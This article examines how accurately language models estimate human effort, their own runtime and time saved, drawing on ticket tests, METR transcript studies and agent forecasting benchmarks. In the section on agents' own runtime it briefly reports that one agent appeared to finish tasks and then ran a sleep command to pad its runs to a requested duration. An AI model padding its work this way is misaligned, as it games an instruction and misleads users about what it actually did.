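# Why language models may overestimate effort: training incentives and the accuracy of their time estimates

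## What a model's time estimate refers to and how it is scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often estimate how long a task would take a person, how long it will take the model itself, or how many hours the model has saved someone. People plan around these estimates, and AI companies have begun using them to measure how much AI speeds up work. Many of the estimates are too high. Part of the error has ordinary causes, such as missing information about the task. Part may come from the way developers train models on human approval, but that is an open question, and it is hard to investigate without first defining what an estimate refers to and what counts as the right answer.

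Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a language model running in software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) to add a login system to a website. The agent's reply includes "this would take an engineer two weeks" and "this will take me an hour". When it finishes, its summary ends with "this saved you three days".

### Three different quantities

The two weeks are an estimate of human effort, the working time a competent person would need to do the task without AI. The hour is the agent's runtime, the clock time it takes to do the task. The three days are the time saved, which is human effort minus the time a person using AI still spends writing instructions, waiting, and reading and fixing the result.

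The three figures may not be consistent. Two working weeks are about 80 hours and three working days are 24, so both claims can be true of the same developer only if they spent about 56 hours supervising a one-hour run. More likely, "an engineer" and "you" are different people, or the figures contradict each other.

Working hours and calendar time are also easy to mix up. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, count a month of work as 167 hours, while a calendar month has about 730. An agent's runtime includes no time off, so reading "two weeks" as calendar time makes the agent in the example look 336 times faster than the engineer, when the ratio in working hours is 80.

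A model's time estimate depends heavily on whose time the question asks about. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 4,100 fresh sessions, varying whether the question asked about "you", a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Swapping "complete" for "finish" changed the estimates by only about a tenth. In the most extreme case, rebuilding a piece of software called LuaJIT, Fable estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person, or roughly two years of full-time work. An estimate like "this will take a while" therefore can't be scored until someone specifies who is doing the work.

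Time saved is the least reliable of the three quantities because it is calculated from other estimates, and their errors carry over. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for each of 100,000 conversations, the hours a competent professional would need without AI and the minutes the user spent with it. The saving is then 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI). This percentage can hide large errors in the amount of time saved. In one example, curriculum work estimated to take 4.5 hours without AI took the user 11 minutes, a saving of 96%. If the work would really have taken 1.5 hours, the saving would fall only to 88%, but the time saved would fall from over four hours to about 80 minutes. Claude also can't see what users do after they close the chat, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably overstates the savings.

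Human effort also differs from time saved. Anthropic reports that 27% of its employees' Claude-assisted work consists of tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. Such a task can require many hours of human effort, yet doing it with Claude saves no time because nobody would have spent those hours on it.

### Where training could check a duration

Developers build a model in stages, and the stages differ in whether anything could compare a duration with a clock.

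A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The target at this stage is always the text as written, so if a forum post contains "the migration took me two days", training pushes the model towards "two days", however long the migration really took. Some text does contain measured times, such as program logs with timestamps, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that these may help agents learn how long common operations take.

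The developer then trains the model to imitate good answers to typical requests, written by people or other models. If an example answer contains "about three hours", the model learns to give similar figures for similar tasks. The figure has been checked only if whoever wrote the example timed the job or looked up a record of it.

In preference training, the next stage, raters compare answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. The developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, on these choices to give preferred answers higher scores, and then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Ordinarily, a rater who sees "two weeks" in one answer and "three days" in the other judges them without any measurement of how long the work takes.

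In reinforcement learning with automatic or model graders, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Estimates of the model's own runtime would be easy to check, because the software running the agent can log when each run starts and stops. Estimates of human effort are much harder to grade, because someone must already have timed a person on the same task. A grader that only runs the code's tests doesn't score the time estimate in the closing summary, and a model grader that only reads the summary is in much the same position as the human rater. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko hypothesise that agents could learn to control their working time from reinforcement learning tasks that emphasise instructions about duration, but their experiments don't test this.

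### What counts as the actual time

Every source of actual times has problems, and some are large enough to change whether an estimate looks too high or too low.

One source is tracked time. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a project management tool, which had records of both the developers' advance estimates and the time they tracked. The tasks were real work done by people who knew the code. But time logs are often rounded or incomplete, and a developer who estimated four hours may be inclined to log close to four hours.

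Timed attempts avoid that problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks while it records their screens. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the typical time of the successful ones as the length of each task.

METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its task times likely overestimate how long an expert would take, because its contractors know much less about the task than someone who does equivalent work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories, one issue that a maintainer had fixed in 5 minutes took a contractor 81 minutes.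 Across the four issues with both timings, contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers.

A model's estimate is hard to score fairly if it assumes a different person from the one whose time was measured. Anthropic's prompt has Claude assume a professional with "all relevant context and background information". An estimate that is right for that person could look like a severe underestimate next to a METR contractor's time. The maintainer, meanwhile, will find a newcomer's figure far too long. Some apparent overestimation may just be this mismatch, so it seems essential to specify the reference person before calling an estimate wrong.

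Timed attempts have smaller flaws too. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors whose recordings Kwa and colleagues reviewed spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Counting only successes also makes tasks look shorter, especially long ones, which contractors failed more than half the time. METR argued in a 2026 analysis that most of its longest task times are probably too high, because the extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. These effects work in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is larger.

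Single timed attempts are quite noisy. METR estimates that 80% of them fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise but is expensive. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

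For long tasks, people mostly rely on expert guesses. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. METR found that 80% of its researchers' guesses were within a factor of four of the true length, which is not much worse than a single timed attempt. Shared bias is the greater worry. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher checked a judge model (here, a language model that estimates human effort from a transcript) against 34 estimates by METR staff. Nobody had timed the same work without AI, so this check wouldn't reveal it if the staff and the judge both guessed too high.

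### Four measures of error

Errors in time estimates are best treated as ratios. Guessing two hours for a one-hour job and one hour for a two-hour job are both misses by a factor of two, although the first adds an hour and the second removes one. For n tasks with estimates e and actual times t, two measures follow:

bias factor = [(e₁/t₁) × (e₂/t₂) × … × (eₙ/tₙ)]^(1/n)

typical deviation = the same calculation, with every ratio below 1 turned upside down first

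The bias factor and the typical deviation are both geometric means, the nth root of the product of n numbers. A bias factor above 1 means overestimation. The minimum typical deviation is 1, which means every estimate was perfect.

Here are two invented models, A and B, on four invented tasks:

| Task | Actual time | A's estimate | A ÷ actual | B's estimate | B ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
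| Fix a broken link | 15 min | 1 h | 4 | 45 min | 3 |
| Add a search filter | 1 h | 2 h | 2 | 3 h | 3 |
| Write a data importer | 4 h | 4 h | 1 | 12 h | 3 |
| Replace the login system | 16 h | 8 h | 0.5 | 48 h | 3 |

A's ratios multiply to 4, and the fourth root of 4 gives a bias factor of 1.41. The typical deviation uses 2 in place of 0.5, so the product is 16 and its fourth root is 2. B's bias factor and typical deviation are both 3.

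A bias factor above 1 doesn't guarantee that the total estimate is too high. A's estimates add up to 15 hours, but the tasks took 21.25 hours in total, because A's one underestimate was on the longest task. The total is therefore also worth checking when estimates are used to plan a whole project.

The compression exponent measures how far estimates stretch with the size of the task. It is the slope β in the fitted line

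log(estimate) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

The slope is 0.5 for A, so when the actual time quadruples, the estimate only doubles. This is compression, where estimates are too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. The slope for B is exactly 1. As Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out, forecasts that are always twice the actual time also have a slope of 1, so a measure of bias is needed alongside the slope.

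Log correlation is the correlation between the logarithms of the estimates and of the actual times. It measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, wherever that line lies. A and B both score a perfect 1, even though B is wrong by a factor of three on every task. A high correlation is good evidence that a model can tell big jobs from small ones, but not that a job it estimates at two weeks will take two weeks. Real forecasts can show the same combination. GPT-5.6 Sol's runtime forecasts in *AgentTime* had a slope of 0.89 but were about three times too long.

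Noise in the actual times lowers both the compression exponent and the log correlation. Suppose about two thirds of the tasks in a test have lengths within a factor of 4.5 of the median, and each task has one timed attempt with as much noise as METR found. A model that estimated every task's true length exactly would then get a compression exponent of about 0.79 and a log correlation of about 0.89. An exponent slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence of compression.

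### The planning fallacy

People tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes three studies by Roger Buehler and colleagues in which groups gave even more optimistic estimates than individuals did. In one study, which used a puzzle, participants were still optimistic after the experimenters told them how long other groups had taken.

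Agents mostly overestimate their own runtime, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. Models' estimates of human effort are less directly comparable, because the model is judging someone else's work. Still, the contrast makes it less likely that models merely copied people's forecasts about their own tasks, since their estimates would then tend to be too low.

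## How model estimates of human effort compare with measured times

Researchers have tested models' estimates of human effort on software tickets, coding sessions and security puzzles. The estimates were mostly too high, but the size of the error varied a lot between tests, and some tests compared the estimates with people's guesses instead of measured times.

### Software tickets with tracked times

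Anthropic's test on 1,000 JIRA tickets from open-source projects, all with tracked times, comes closest to a direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only each ticket's title and description and asked for a number of hours with no explanation. The developers who estimated the tickets in advance had a large advantage, since they knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took. Anthropic also tried a prompt that included ten example tickets with their actual times.

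| Who estimated | Rank correlation with tracked time | Log correlation with tracked time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the tickets by how long they took. By that measure, Claude's estimates were "only slightly worse" than the developers', according to Anthropic.

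The gap between the developers and Claude is much wider on the log correlation, which also reflects how much longer one ticket took than another. Squaring this correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains, which is about 45% for the developers' estimates and 21% for Claude's. Claude's estimates therefore leave most of the difference between quick and slow tickets unexplained. Some of the developers' lead may be artificial, since their estimates may have influenced the hours they logged.

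Claude overestimated how long short tickets would take and underestimated long ones, and it was more prone to overestimate than the developers were. Anthropic infers that real tasks probably vary more in length than Claude's estimates suggest, and may be "slightly shorter" overall. Anthropic gives no bias factor, so "slightly" is the only indication of the average error's size.

The log correlation by itself implies quite a lot of compression. The slope of the fitted line depends on the correlation r and on how widely the estimates and the actual times vary:

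compression exponent = r × (standard deviation of log estimates ÷ standard deviation of log actual times)

Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the tracked times, so its exponent could reach 1 only if the estimates varied more than twice as widely as those times on the log scale. Anthropic instead found that Claude's estimates were much more compressed than the developers' estimates.

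Because of compression, the same model can overestimate severely on a test of small fixes and underestimate severely on a test of large projects, so it is hard to give a single figure for how much it overestimates. Suppose a model's exponent were 0.5 and its estimates were correct for two-hour tasks. It would then estimate 42 minutes for a 15-minute fix, nearly three times the actual time, and 8 hours for a 32-hour project, a quarter of the actual time.

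This compression of time estimates also affects comparisons between kinds of work. In the conversations Anthropic studied, Claude's estimates averaged 2 hours for management tasks and about half an hour for food preparation tasks, such as planning a menu. If estimates grow with the square root of real working time (an exponent of 0.5), that fourfold gap would correspond to a sixteenfold gap in real working time. The true exponent is unknown, especially outside software, but Anthropic acknowledges that the real differences between occupations could be larger than it reports.

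Ten examples changed the correlations only slightly. The log correlation rose by 0.02 and the rank correlation fell by 0.05. The examples could still have reduced Claude's bias, which correlations don't measure.

Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated better with the tracked times than Sonnet 4's did. It suggests that estimates may keep improving as models do, though two models are weak evidence for a trend. Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, so its results may not apply to current models.

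### Stable estimates can still be wrong

Anthropic also tested how much Claude's estimates depend on the wording of the question. It ran several versions of the prompt, each on 1,800 conversations. One version asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" and another about a "skilled professional". The log correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93.

This agreement between wordings is reassuring about noise in the estimates, but it is almost no evidence of whether they are biased. The agreement would look just as good if one wording produced estimates 50% longer than another. Anthropic makes a similar point and ran the ticket test for that reason.

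The ticket test doesn't fully match how Anthropic uses Claude's estimates, either. In Anthropic's productivity research, Claude read a whole conversation, including the finished work, and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before estimating how long a professional would have needed. On the tickets, it saw a short description of work that nobody had started and had to answer with only a number. I expect the conversations to be easier to judge, but a long, polished answer could make a small request look like a large job.

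The tickets were also all for software work, whereas the conversations included legal work, lesson planning and financial analysis. Anthropic says it has no real-world data to check those estimates against.

### Coding sessions

*Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (Deng, 2026) describes a METR study that gave its judge model much more information than a ticket contains. Seven METR technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their January 2026 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised what the agent did and kept the code changes in full. GPT-5, the judge, then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have taken to produce the successful part of the work. The study used 34 staff estimates to check the judge.

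Four staff members estimated the human effort for 26 of their own transcripts. A fifth estimated it for eight more, using only the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The log correlation between the model judge's estimates and the staff's was 0.83. On average the judge was within a factor of two to three of the human estimate, with occasional larger misses. It gave the longer estimate in most of the 34 cases.

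Deng notes that 0.83 is higher than the JIRA test's correlations, including the developers' 0.67. But the developers predicted tracked hours before doing the work, while GPT-5 tried to match someone else's guess about finished work. Two guesses about the same session can agree because both are based on the same visible clues, such as the amount of code. For one staff member, lines of code committed per day accounted for about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates.

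The sample is also small. If the 34 pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.83 would run from roughly 0.68 to 0.91, but several pairs came from the same people.

Deng suggests four reasons why the judge's estimates were too long:

- The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left the session without complaining, even when the work had failed.
- It read each transcript in isolation, so it missed cases where a later session undid the work or was a second attempt at it.
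- It included some work that existed only because an agent was involved, such as breaking a job into small steps that a person would skip.
- METR staff specialise in the tasks they do, so they finish them faster than a generic experienced engineer.

All of these reasons could hold even if the judge knew how fast people work. The first three concern which work it counted, and the last concerns which person it had in mind. A judge could accurately estimate how long it takes to write and test a function and still produce an inflated total by including functions that nobody kept. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency to exaggerate durations than one might infer from the two-to-threefold error, but it is still good evidence that totals built from transcripts tend to be too high.

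A second check also suggested that the model's estimates were too high. For a few days, Deng asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every answer was lower than the figure estimated from that person's transcripts, and most were below the estimate's 90% confidence interval. The staff members were also guessing, so their answers don't establish which figures were more accurate.

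### From estimated hours to savings factors

Deng divided the judge's estimate of human effort by the time each person spent working with Claude Code. She measured that time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window only once if several sessions overlapped. This measure is imprecise because a single short message counts as ten minutes of work, and half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted.

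The resulting time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. A factor of 13 means the work would have taken 13 times as long without AI. Deng reads these figures as soft upper bounds on how much more productive the staff became.

If the judge's estimates were double the correct times, the highest factor would fall from 13 to 6.5 and the lowest from 1.5 to 0.75, which would mean that Claude Code had slowed that person down. Random errors partly cancel when many sessions are added up, but consistent overestimation does not. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of a large saving for the person at the top of the range than of any saving for the person at the bottom. Deng claims only that the method should help to distinguish savings of 1, 10 and 100 times.

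Even a correct savings factor would overstate productivity, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member assessed eight code changes and judged that 3.5 of them would have been skipped without AI. Those changes made up about 47% of that person's estimated human effort.

People also do plenty of work without an agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours (16 of coding and four of meetings) instead of eight, so the overall factor is only 2.5.

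The person with the highest savings factor also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at once. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may well save time, since one person can supervise several jobs. It also makes extra work easy to start, and Deng cautions that some of the additional tasks may have been worth less.

### Security puzzles and GitHub issues

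Models from other companies make similar errors. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to estimate human effort on two sets of tasks, as a comparison for their own method, which uses AI models' performance on tasks to predict how long those tasks take people. Their prompts were fuller than Anthropic's ticket prompt. They included the task description, some background and example durations covering the expected range, and asked for a justification along with the estimate.

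The first set was Cybench, a collection of puzzles from cybersecurity competitions. Both models got the order of the puzzles broadly right but consistently overestimated how long each one took. BRIDGE's predictions fell between half and double the recorded time for 92.3% of the puzzles, a much larger share than for either model's estimates.

The recorded times probably make the models' estimates look less accurate than they are. Cybench uses first-solve times, which measure how long the first team in a competition took to solve the puzzle. The models were estimating how long an expert would take, and the fastest of many teams is likely to beat a typical expert. If a typical expert needs twice as long as the first team, a perfect estimate for that expert would count as a twofold overestimate.

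METR's own measurements also depend on the choice of reference person. METR (2026) says different conventions for human times could change its results by more than a factor of 1.25.

The second set was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Human annotators had sorted them into four time bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. The main problem was that both models' estimates covered such a narrow range that they separated the longer bands poorly. The annotators' bands are also judgements, so this comparison can't show how long the issues really took.

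Gemini and GPT-5.2 showed the same compression that Claude showed in Anthropic's ticket test, so it isn't specific to Claude. Both models also had example durations and room to justify their answers, so the compression can't be caused entirely by a prompt that demands a bare number.

The prompt could have lengthened the estimates, especially for small fixes. Liu and colleagues told the models to assume an engineer who has to understand the existing code, write proper tests and check that the change breaks nothing else. Those steps might add little to a four-hour job, but they could easily take longer than making a one-line correction.

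### What an overestimate does to the time saved

Across Anthropic's 100,000 conversations, Claude's estimates imply that the average task would take a person 1.4 hours (84 minutes) without AI, and that AI reduces this by about 80%, to about 17 minutes. If the task would really have taken 42 minutes without AI, then AI saves only 25 minutes instead of 67, a reduction of 60%.

More generally, suppose the estimate of human effort is too high by a factor b and the estimated saving is s, written as a fraction. If the time spent with AI is correct, then

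true saving = 1 − b × (1 − s)

In the example, this gives a saving of 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, or 60%. The saving falls to zero when b reaches 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 5 for an estimated saving of 80% but only 1.25 for an estimated saving of 20%.

Overestimating human effort therefore affects small estimated savings much more than large ones. Claude estimated that AI saves about 95% of the time on compiling information from reports, and if it overestimated the human time twofold, the saving would still be about 90%. The same error would reduce the saving on hardware issues from 56% to 12%. For checking diagnostic images, where Claude estimated a 20% saving, a 25% overestimate would mean that AI saves no time. Claude's estimates are better evidence that AI speeds up compiling information from reports than that it speeds up checking diagnostic images.

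These calculations treat the 17 minutes as correct, but that figure is also an estimate. Claude read each conversation and judged how long the user had spent typing, reading and thinking. If both of its estimates were double the true times, the true figures would be 42 minutes without AI and about 8 with it. The saving would still be 80%, but the minutes saved would halve. Errors in the same direction can cancel in this way, but the ticket test covered only human effort, so it can't show whether they cancel here. They are less likely to cancel in Deng's savings factors because she took the users' time from their messages.

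Work after the conversation has the opposite effect. If the true human effort is 42 minutes and the user spends another 15 minutes checking and correcting Claude's answer, the total time with AI rises to 32 minutes and the saving falls to 24%.

That would be much closer to the results of randomized trials of people working with and without AI. Anthropic lists savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14% from such trials, and some in which AI made people slower. Overestimated human effort could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Claude would have to overestimate human effort by a factor of 3.7 to turn a true saving of 26% into an estimated saving of 80%. Anthropic suggests two other explanations: its method misses later work, and many of the trials used older models.

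### From time saved to economic growth

Anthropic used the same estimates to calculate that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. Growth has averaged 1.8% a year since 2019, so this would double it.

For each type of task, Anthropic calculated the gain as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the time without AI to the time with AI. It then weighted these gains by the share of working time each task takes up in an occupation, and by the occupation's share of US wages. Claude also estimated the shares of working time, so its judgement of durations entered the calculation twice. Tasks missing from the sample counted as having no gain.

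Because the gain is the logarithm of the speedup, overestimating human effort by a factor b adds ln(b) to the gain for every task. A saving of 80% is a fivefold speedup, which gives a gain of ln(5), or 1.61. If the estimate of human effort is double the true value, ln(2), or 0.69, of that gain is spurious, which is 43% of the total.

The table applies this to a simplified economy in which every task Claude speeds up has the same 80% estimated time saving and the same error.

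| Overestimate of human effort | True human effort | True time saved | True saving | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 min | 67 min | 80% | 1.8 points |
| 1.25 times | 67 min | 50 min | 75% | 1.6 points |
| 1.5 times | 56 min | 39 min | 70% | 1.3 points |
| 2 times | 42 min | 25 min | 60% | 1.0 points |
| 3 times | 28 min | 11 min | 40% | 0.6 points |

It is unclear which row is closest to the truth. Anthropic describes real tasks as "slightly shorter", which suggests a row near the top of the table. The two-to-threefold errors in METR's study suggest a lower one, but part of that error came from counting unnecessary agent work, which may be less of a problem in ordinary chats. Because of compression, Claude may also underestimate the longest tasks and so understate the gains on them. I think the table is best used to see how sensitive the growth figure is, not to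 replace Anthropic's estimate with a lower one.

Anthropic says the 1.8 points are not a forecast. The calculation assumes that AI reaches every relevant job within ten years, which could make the figure too high, and that the models don't improve in the meantime, which could make it too low. Anthropic also notes that lists of job tasks leave out relationships and tacit knowledge, that AI's work may be worse than a professional's, and that the largest gains from past technologies came when companies reorganised around them.

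### The later revision

Two months later, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) revised the calculation using a million conversations from Claude's chat service and a million records from its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. The revision again started from 1.8 points a year.

They then adjusted the growth figure for failed tasks by multiplying each task's gain by its success rate. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the chat conversations and 49% of the API records. The adjustment reduced the growth figure to 1.2 percentage points for chat and 1.0 for the API.

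Appel and colleagues next adjusted for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same number of hours in the classroom, so faster planning may add little to the teacher's overall productivity. When they assumed that workers can't easily substitute one task for another, the estimates fell to 0.8 and 0.6 points. When they assumed instead that workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most, the estimates before allowing for failure rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

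None of these changes corrects for overestimated hours. The success rate reduces the gain from each task, but the gain still depends on Claude's original estimate of human effort. In the simplified economy above, if Claude's estimates were twice the true hours, correcting them would reduce the 1.2 points for chat to about 0.7.

The growth figure is even more sensitive to which tasks the calculation includes. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. Without that restriction, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. They chose the cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result for chat, so getting 1.8 again does not independently support that figure.

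The January report also puts average human effort much higher, at 3.1 hours compared with 1.4 hours in November. A change in method may explain much of this. In November, Anthropic took the median estimate for each type of task before averaging, which limits the influence of unusually long conversations. The January figure averages over individual conversations, so a few very large jobs can raise it considerably. Anyone quoting an average number of hours saved should check which method was used.

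### Newer evidence from 2026

Appel and colleagues relied mainly on the earlier ticket test to judge the accuracy of the time estimates. They found that Claude's estimates improved substantially when it reasoned in writing before answering, which the ticket prompt had not allowed. The newer prompts may therefore work better than the ticket test suggests. But they assessed their new measures against a human researcher's ratings, so this evidence doesn't show how close the estimates are to measured times.

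Anthropic's *Economic Index report* of March 2026 found that the estimated human effort per chat conversation fell by about two minutes between November 2025 and February 2026, as users asked more everyday questions about things like sports and home maintenance. A constant bias matters less in a comparison over time because it affects both estimates. But two minutes is only about 1% of the 3.1-hour average, so a very small shift in how Claude judges durations could produce a change of that size.

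Anthropic's June 2026 report instead used a survey linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, 86% of whom said that AI had made them faster. This makes it less likely that the time savings are only an artefact of Claude's estimates. But the survey left out infrequent users, who may have found Claude less helpful, and people could feel faster whether they saved 80% of their time, 60% or much less.

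## How well agents forecast their own runtime

Agents mostly overestimate their own runtime, as models do with human effort. But they tend to underestimate how much text they will have to process.

### Forecasts on 222 tasks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding whole programs. They tested three models in their developers' own agent software: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would need. It did the task in a separate session with no time limit, while a timer outside its workspace recorded the runtime. Separate sessions matter because an agent that has just forecast 20 minutes might work towards that figure.

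| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical deviation | Bias factor | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 | about 3 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.89 |

All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, so Sol's larger bias seems to come from finishing sooner, not from giving longer forecasts.

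If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, dividing Sol's forecasts by three would reduce their typical deviation from 3.8 to about 2.6. Dividing Astra's forecasts by 1.4 would reduce their typical deviation only from 2.9 to about 2.8, because they are often far too high or far too low.

The compression exponents are close to 1. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.78 to 0.99 for Fable, 0.78 to 1.01 for Sol and 0.97 to 1.29 for Astra. With an exponent of 0.89, a tenfold increase in runtime lowers the ratio of forecast to runtime by about a fifth. Models' estimates of human effort are compressed much more.

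Some error is unavoidable, because an agent can take different amounts of time on the same task and each agent did each task only once. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 coding tasks four times. They measured usage in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the longest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. If runtimes vary by a similar amount, even a forecaster who knew each task's typical runtime would be off by a factor of about 1.3 on a single run. The agents' forecasts were typically off by much larger factors, from 2.6 to 3.8.

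Forecasting is also harder because the agent decides when to stop. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by asking agents to work for a set time. On one open-ended optimisation task, Fable worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150. A forecast for such a task is partly a guess about when the agent will decide its answer is good enough.

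An agent can keep to a requested time without being good at forecasting its own runtime. Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, with a typical deviation of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. In the runs with a requested time, it could check a clock and adjust, or pad the run by waiting. In 14 of 158 runs with usable transcripts, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep.

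### Forecasts of about an hour and a half

A preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found much less accurate forecasts. They used only ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent experiments with a working program, reads its documentation, and then rebuilds it from scratch. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to forecast their runtime in the first line of their output and then do the task.

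Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85, so Opus looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes, about four times its average runtime of 17.5 minutes. The compression exponents were 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. With Opus's exponent, a job that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long.

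Opus's good average was therefore mostly luck, because its usual guess happened to be close to its usual runtime. Its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time in 64% of cases, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. But when Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were about as far off as GPT-5.5's on the same tasks.

These exponents are probably so much lower than those on the 222 tasks mainly because the ProgramBench tasks cover a narrower range of lengths. Opus's runs on ProgramBench took between 10 and 177 minutes and GPT-5.5's took between 5 and 38, whereas the larger set also includes questions that an agent can answer in about a minute. An agent can get a high exponent on a mixed set just by recognising what kind of task it has.

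Suppose an agent forecasts 1 minute for every quiz question and 60 minutes for every programming project. Three questions take 30 seconds, 1 minute and 2 minutes, and three projects take 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The exponent is zero within each kind of task, because the forecast never changes, but it is 0.93 across all six tasks.

An exponent near 1 on the 222 tasks is therefore good evidence that agents can tell a quiz question from a software project, but they may still be poor at predicting which of two software projects will take longer, for which the exponent is only weak evidence. Chance variation between runs also lowers the exponent more when the tasks span a narrow range of runtimes, because it then accounts for a larger share of the differences between them.

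The two studies also used different models and different ways of asking for the forecast, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that their preliminary work doesn't separate these effects. Newer models may forecast better. Asking for a number in the first line might also encourage a stock answer, although the agents in the larger test also had to forecast before trying the task.

A follow-up on ProgramBench with Opus 5 and Sol used separate sessions and gave the agent increasing amounts of information: the task description alone, then the documentation as well, and then also a workspace where it could experiment. The extra information didn't consistently make forecasts more accurate, and it made Sol's forecasts longer. Inspecting a program can help an agent judge how complex the job is, but Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes regardless of the program. Opus 5 ran for a median of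 93 minutes.

The choice of tasks also affects the average bias. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier write-up of the project, reported that Sol overestimated its runtime by a factor of about 7 and Fable by about 3, with the worst errors on short tasks. In the later test, the factors were 3 for Sol and 1.3 for Fable 5.1. The newer model version could explain Fable's change, but Sol was in both tests, so its change is more likely due to different tasks or a different set-up.

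### Short tasks and older models

The largest overestimates occur on tasks that take seconds. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to forecast their runtimes on 68 short tasks, such as writing a haiku, fixing a bug or summarising a document. Most took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated, with median forecasts of 0.55 times the actual time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these ratios are weak evidence of how large the error is in current models.

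GPT-5's and GPT-4o's forecasts rose with the actual times, with log correlations of 0.65 and 0.45, but the small models' forecasts showed no reliable relationship. Although OLMo's median was low, the model overestimated easy tasks by a factor of 1.8 and underestimated the hardest ones by a factor of about 2.6.

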